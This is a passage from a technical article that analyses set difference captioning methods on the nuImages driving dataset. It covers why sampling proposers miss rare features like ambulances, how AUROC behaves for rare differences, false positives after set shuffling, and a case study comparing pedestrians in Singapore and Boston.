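|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 5% | 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 6% | 0.06% |
| 0.0054% (ambulances) | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.0002% |

The last row uses an example from Truetsch and colleagues, who report that 42 of the 784,444 vehicle annotations in nuImages are ambulances. That total seems too high for vehicles alone, since it is close to the dataset's 800,000 labelled objects of all kinds. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, counted about 332,637 vehicles in the training and validation sets, which contain 90% of the images. With this smaller total, the chance of sampling at least one ambulance rises to 0.8%, which is still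 negligible.

The ranker can't correct this, because "ambulances" won't be among the candidates it receives. The proposer would need about 300 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a feature found in 1% of the set, and about 3,000 for a feature found in 0.1%. For ambulances, it would need about 56,000, based on the larger total.

Sampling doesn't explain the whole decline, though. Accuracy has already begun to fall at a concentration of 0.3, even though a round of 20 target images includes six relevant ones on average. The irrelevant images probably also differ between the two samples by chance, and these differences can displace the real one from the ten candidates.

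Even a correct candidate can rank too low when the difference is rare. If 1% of the target images show pink cars, no reference images do, and the remaining images have similar scores in both sets, the AUROC for "pink cars" can't exceed about 0.505. With 1,000 images per set, the AUROC of a meaningless description varies by about 0.013 through chance. If the other 29 candidates were meaningless and independent of one another, the highest-scoring one would typically reach about 0.526, above the true description. With 100,000 images per set, it would typically reach only about 0.503, so a ranker can detect very rare differences, but only in very large sets.

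A proposer could instead search the whole collection for candidates. KIT-MRT's code lets developers write one that receives every image. It could, for example, group similar crops and then describe the small groups, much as Siglidis and Belongie did with film posters. A rare kind of vehicle might then form its own group.

nuImages already has a label for ambulances, so an engineer can simply count them in both sets without any captions. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75% of the images in nuImages were chosen for being difficult, with a particular focus on rare classes and on rain, snow and night. Even so, the dataset has only 42 ambulances. Set difference captioning is most useful for features without a label, but if such a feature is as rare as an ambulance, the sampling proposer will almost certainly miss it.

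### Answers from shuffled sets

The single-stage variant did badly at low concentrations but surprisingly well at low purity. As mentioned earlier, it still gave the original answer for 35% of the pairs at 0% purity.

Suppose A originally showed parked cars and B showed stopped cars with drivers. After complete shuffling, a sample of 100 images from either set contains about 50 of each kind. Because the model is prompted to find a difference, it may still assign one kind to A and the other to B. Random variation can make this more likely, since the number of parked cars in the two samples will typically differ by about seven.

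If the 35% refers to the model's first answer, and the model can only guess which kind belongs to which set, it may have named one of the two kinds for about 70% of the pairs, because half of those answers would match the original labels by chance.

These matches are false positives, since "parked cars" now has a difference score of zero. An engineer who acted on one might collect more pictures of parked cars for a dataset that already has as many as the other. The two-stage methods mostly avoid this mistake because the ranker compares scores across all the images, and the AUROC for "parked cars" would be close to 0.5.

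Truetsch and colleagues conclude that concentration is a better test than purity, because a method can't do well on it merely by recognizing two kinds of image. Shuffling is still a useful check on real data. An auditor can pool the two sets, split them at random and run the method again. If it returns the same description, the original result is not evidence of a difference.

### Pedestrians in Singapore and Boston

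The researchers also applied the two-stage, image-based method to a question without a known answer. They imagined a company that operates self-driving cars in Boston and wants to expand to Singapore. The target set contained cropped images of pedestrians from Queenstown, a district of Singapore, and the reference set contained similar images from Boston's Seaport district.

The researchers found support for all eight of the top descriptions in nuImages annotations or in outside sources such as public statistics. Five of the eight concern construction, including "people wearing work vests" and "people in construction zones", so the list amounts to one main finding and three others. The researchers suggest testing how well the car detects construction workers, who may be rare in its training data, and whether building sites near the road create further hazards.

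The three lowest-ranked descriptions, which include "people wearing t-shirts", had AUROCs between 0.541 and 0.547. An AUROC of 0.54 is only slightly better than chance, so the description barely helps to identify where any single picture came from. If the scores were perfect yes-or-no judgments, this AUROC would mean a gap of eight percentage points, such as 10% of pedestrians in Singapore and 2% in Boston. If those pedestrians were construction workers, a fivefold difference in how often a car meets them could matter a great deal. But 58% and 50% would give the same AUROC, so someone has to count the pictures to learn the actual shares.

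The evidence varies in strength. nuImages labels construction workers separately, which provides an independent count of their share of the pedestrians in each district. For the t-shirts, the researchers cite average yearly temperatures of 27.8 °C in Singapore and 11.0 °C in Boston. This makes the description plausible but doesn't show what the people in the pictures wore. Boston's summers are much warmer than its yearly average, so the comparison also depends on when the cars recorded the images. A stricter check would mix the eight descriptions with false ones and have people count the crops in both sets that match each description, without knowing which city each crop came from.

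Even accurate counts would describe nuImages rather than the two cities. Its makers chose most of the images to favor rare classes and difficult conditions, as Fong and colleagues explain, so construction workers may be more common in the dataset than on the streets. Many crops can also show the same building site, so a few large sites along the route could account for most of the construction finding. An engineer deciding what to add to the training data needs to know how common construction workers are in the dataset. But estimating how often a car will meet them in Queenstown would require images sampled uniformly from many drives, which is how the makers chose the remaining 25% of nuImages.

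Comparing images from two cities can't reveal a shortcoming that both sets share, just as comparing two image generators can't reveal a shortcoming common to both. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had annotators label the age, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets, including nuImages. Children, wheelchair users and people on personal mobility devices were extremely rare. If wheelchair users are equally rare in the Boston and Singapore images, even a perfect set difference captioning method would not mention them.
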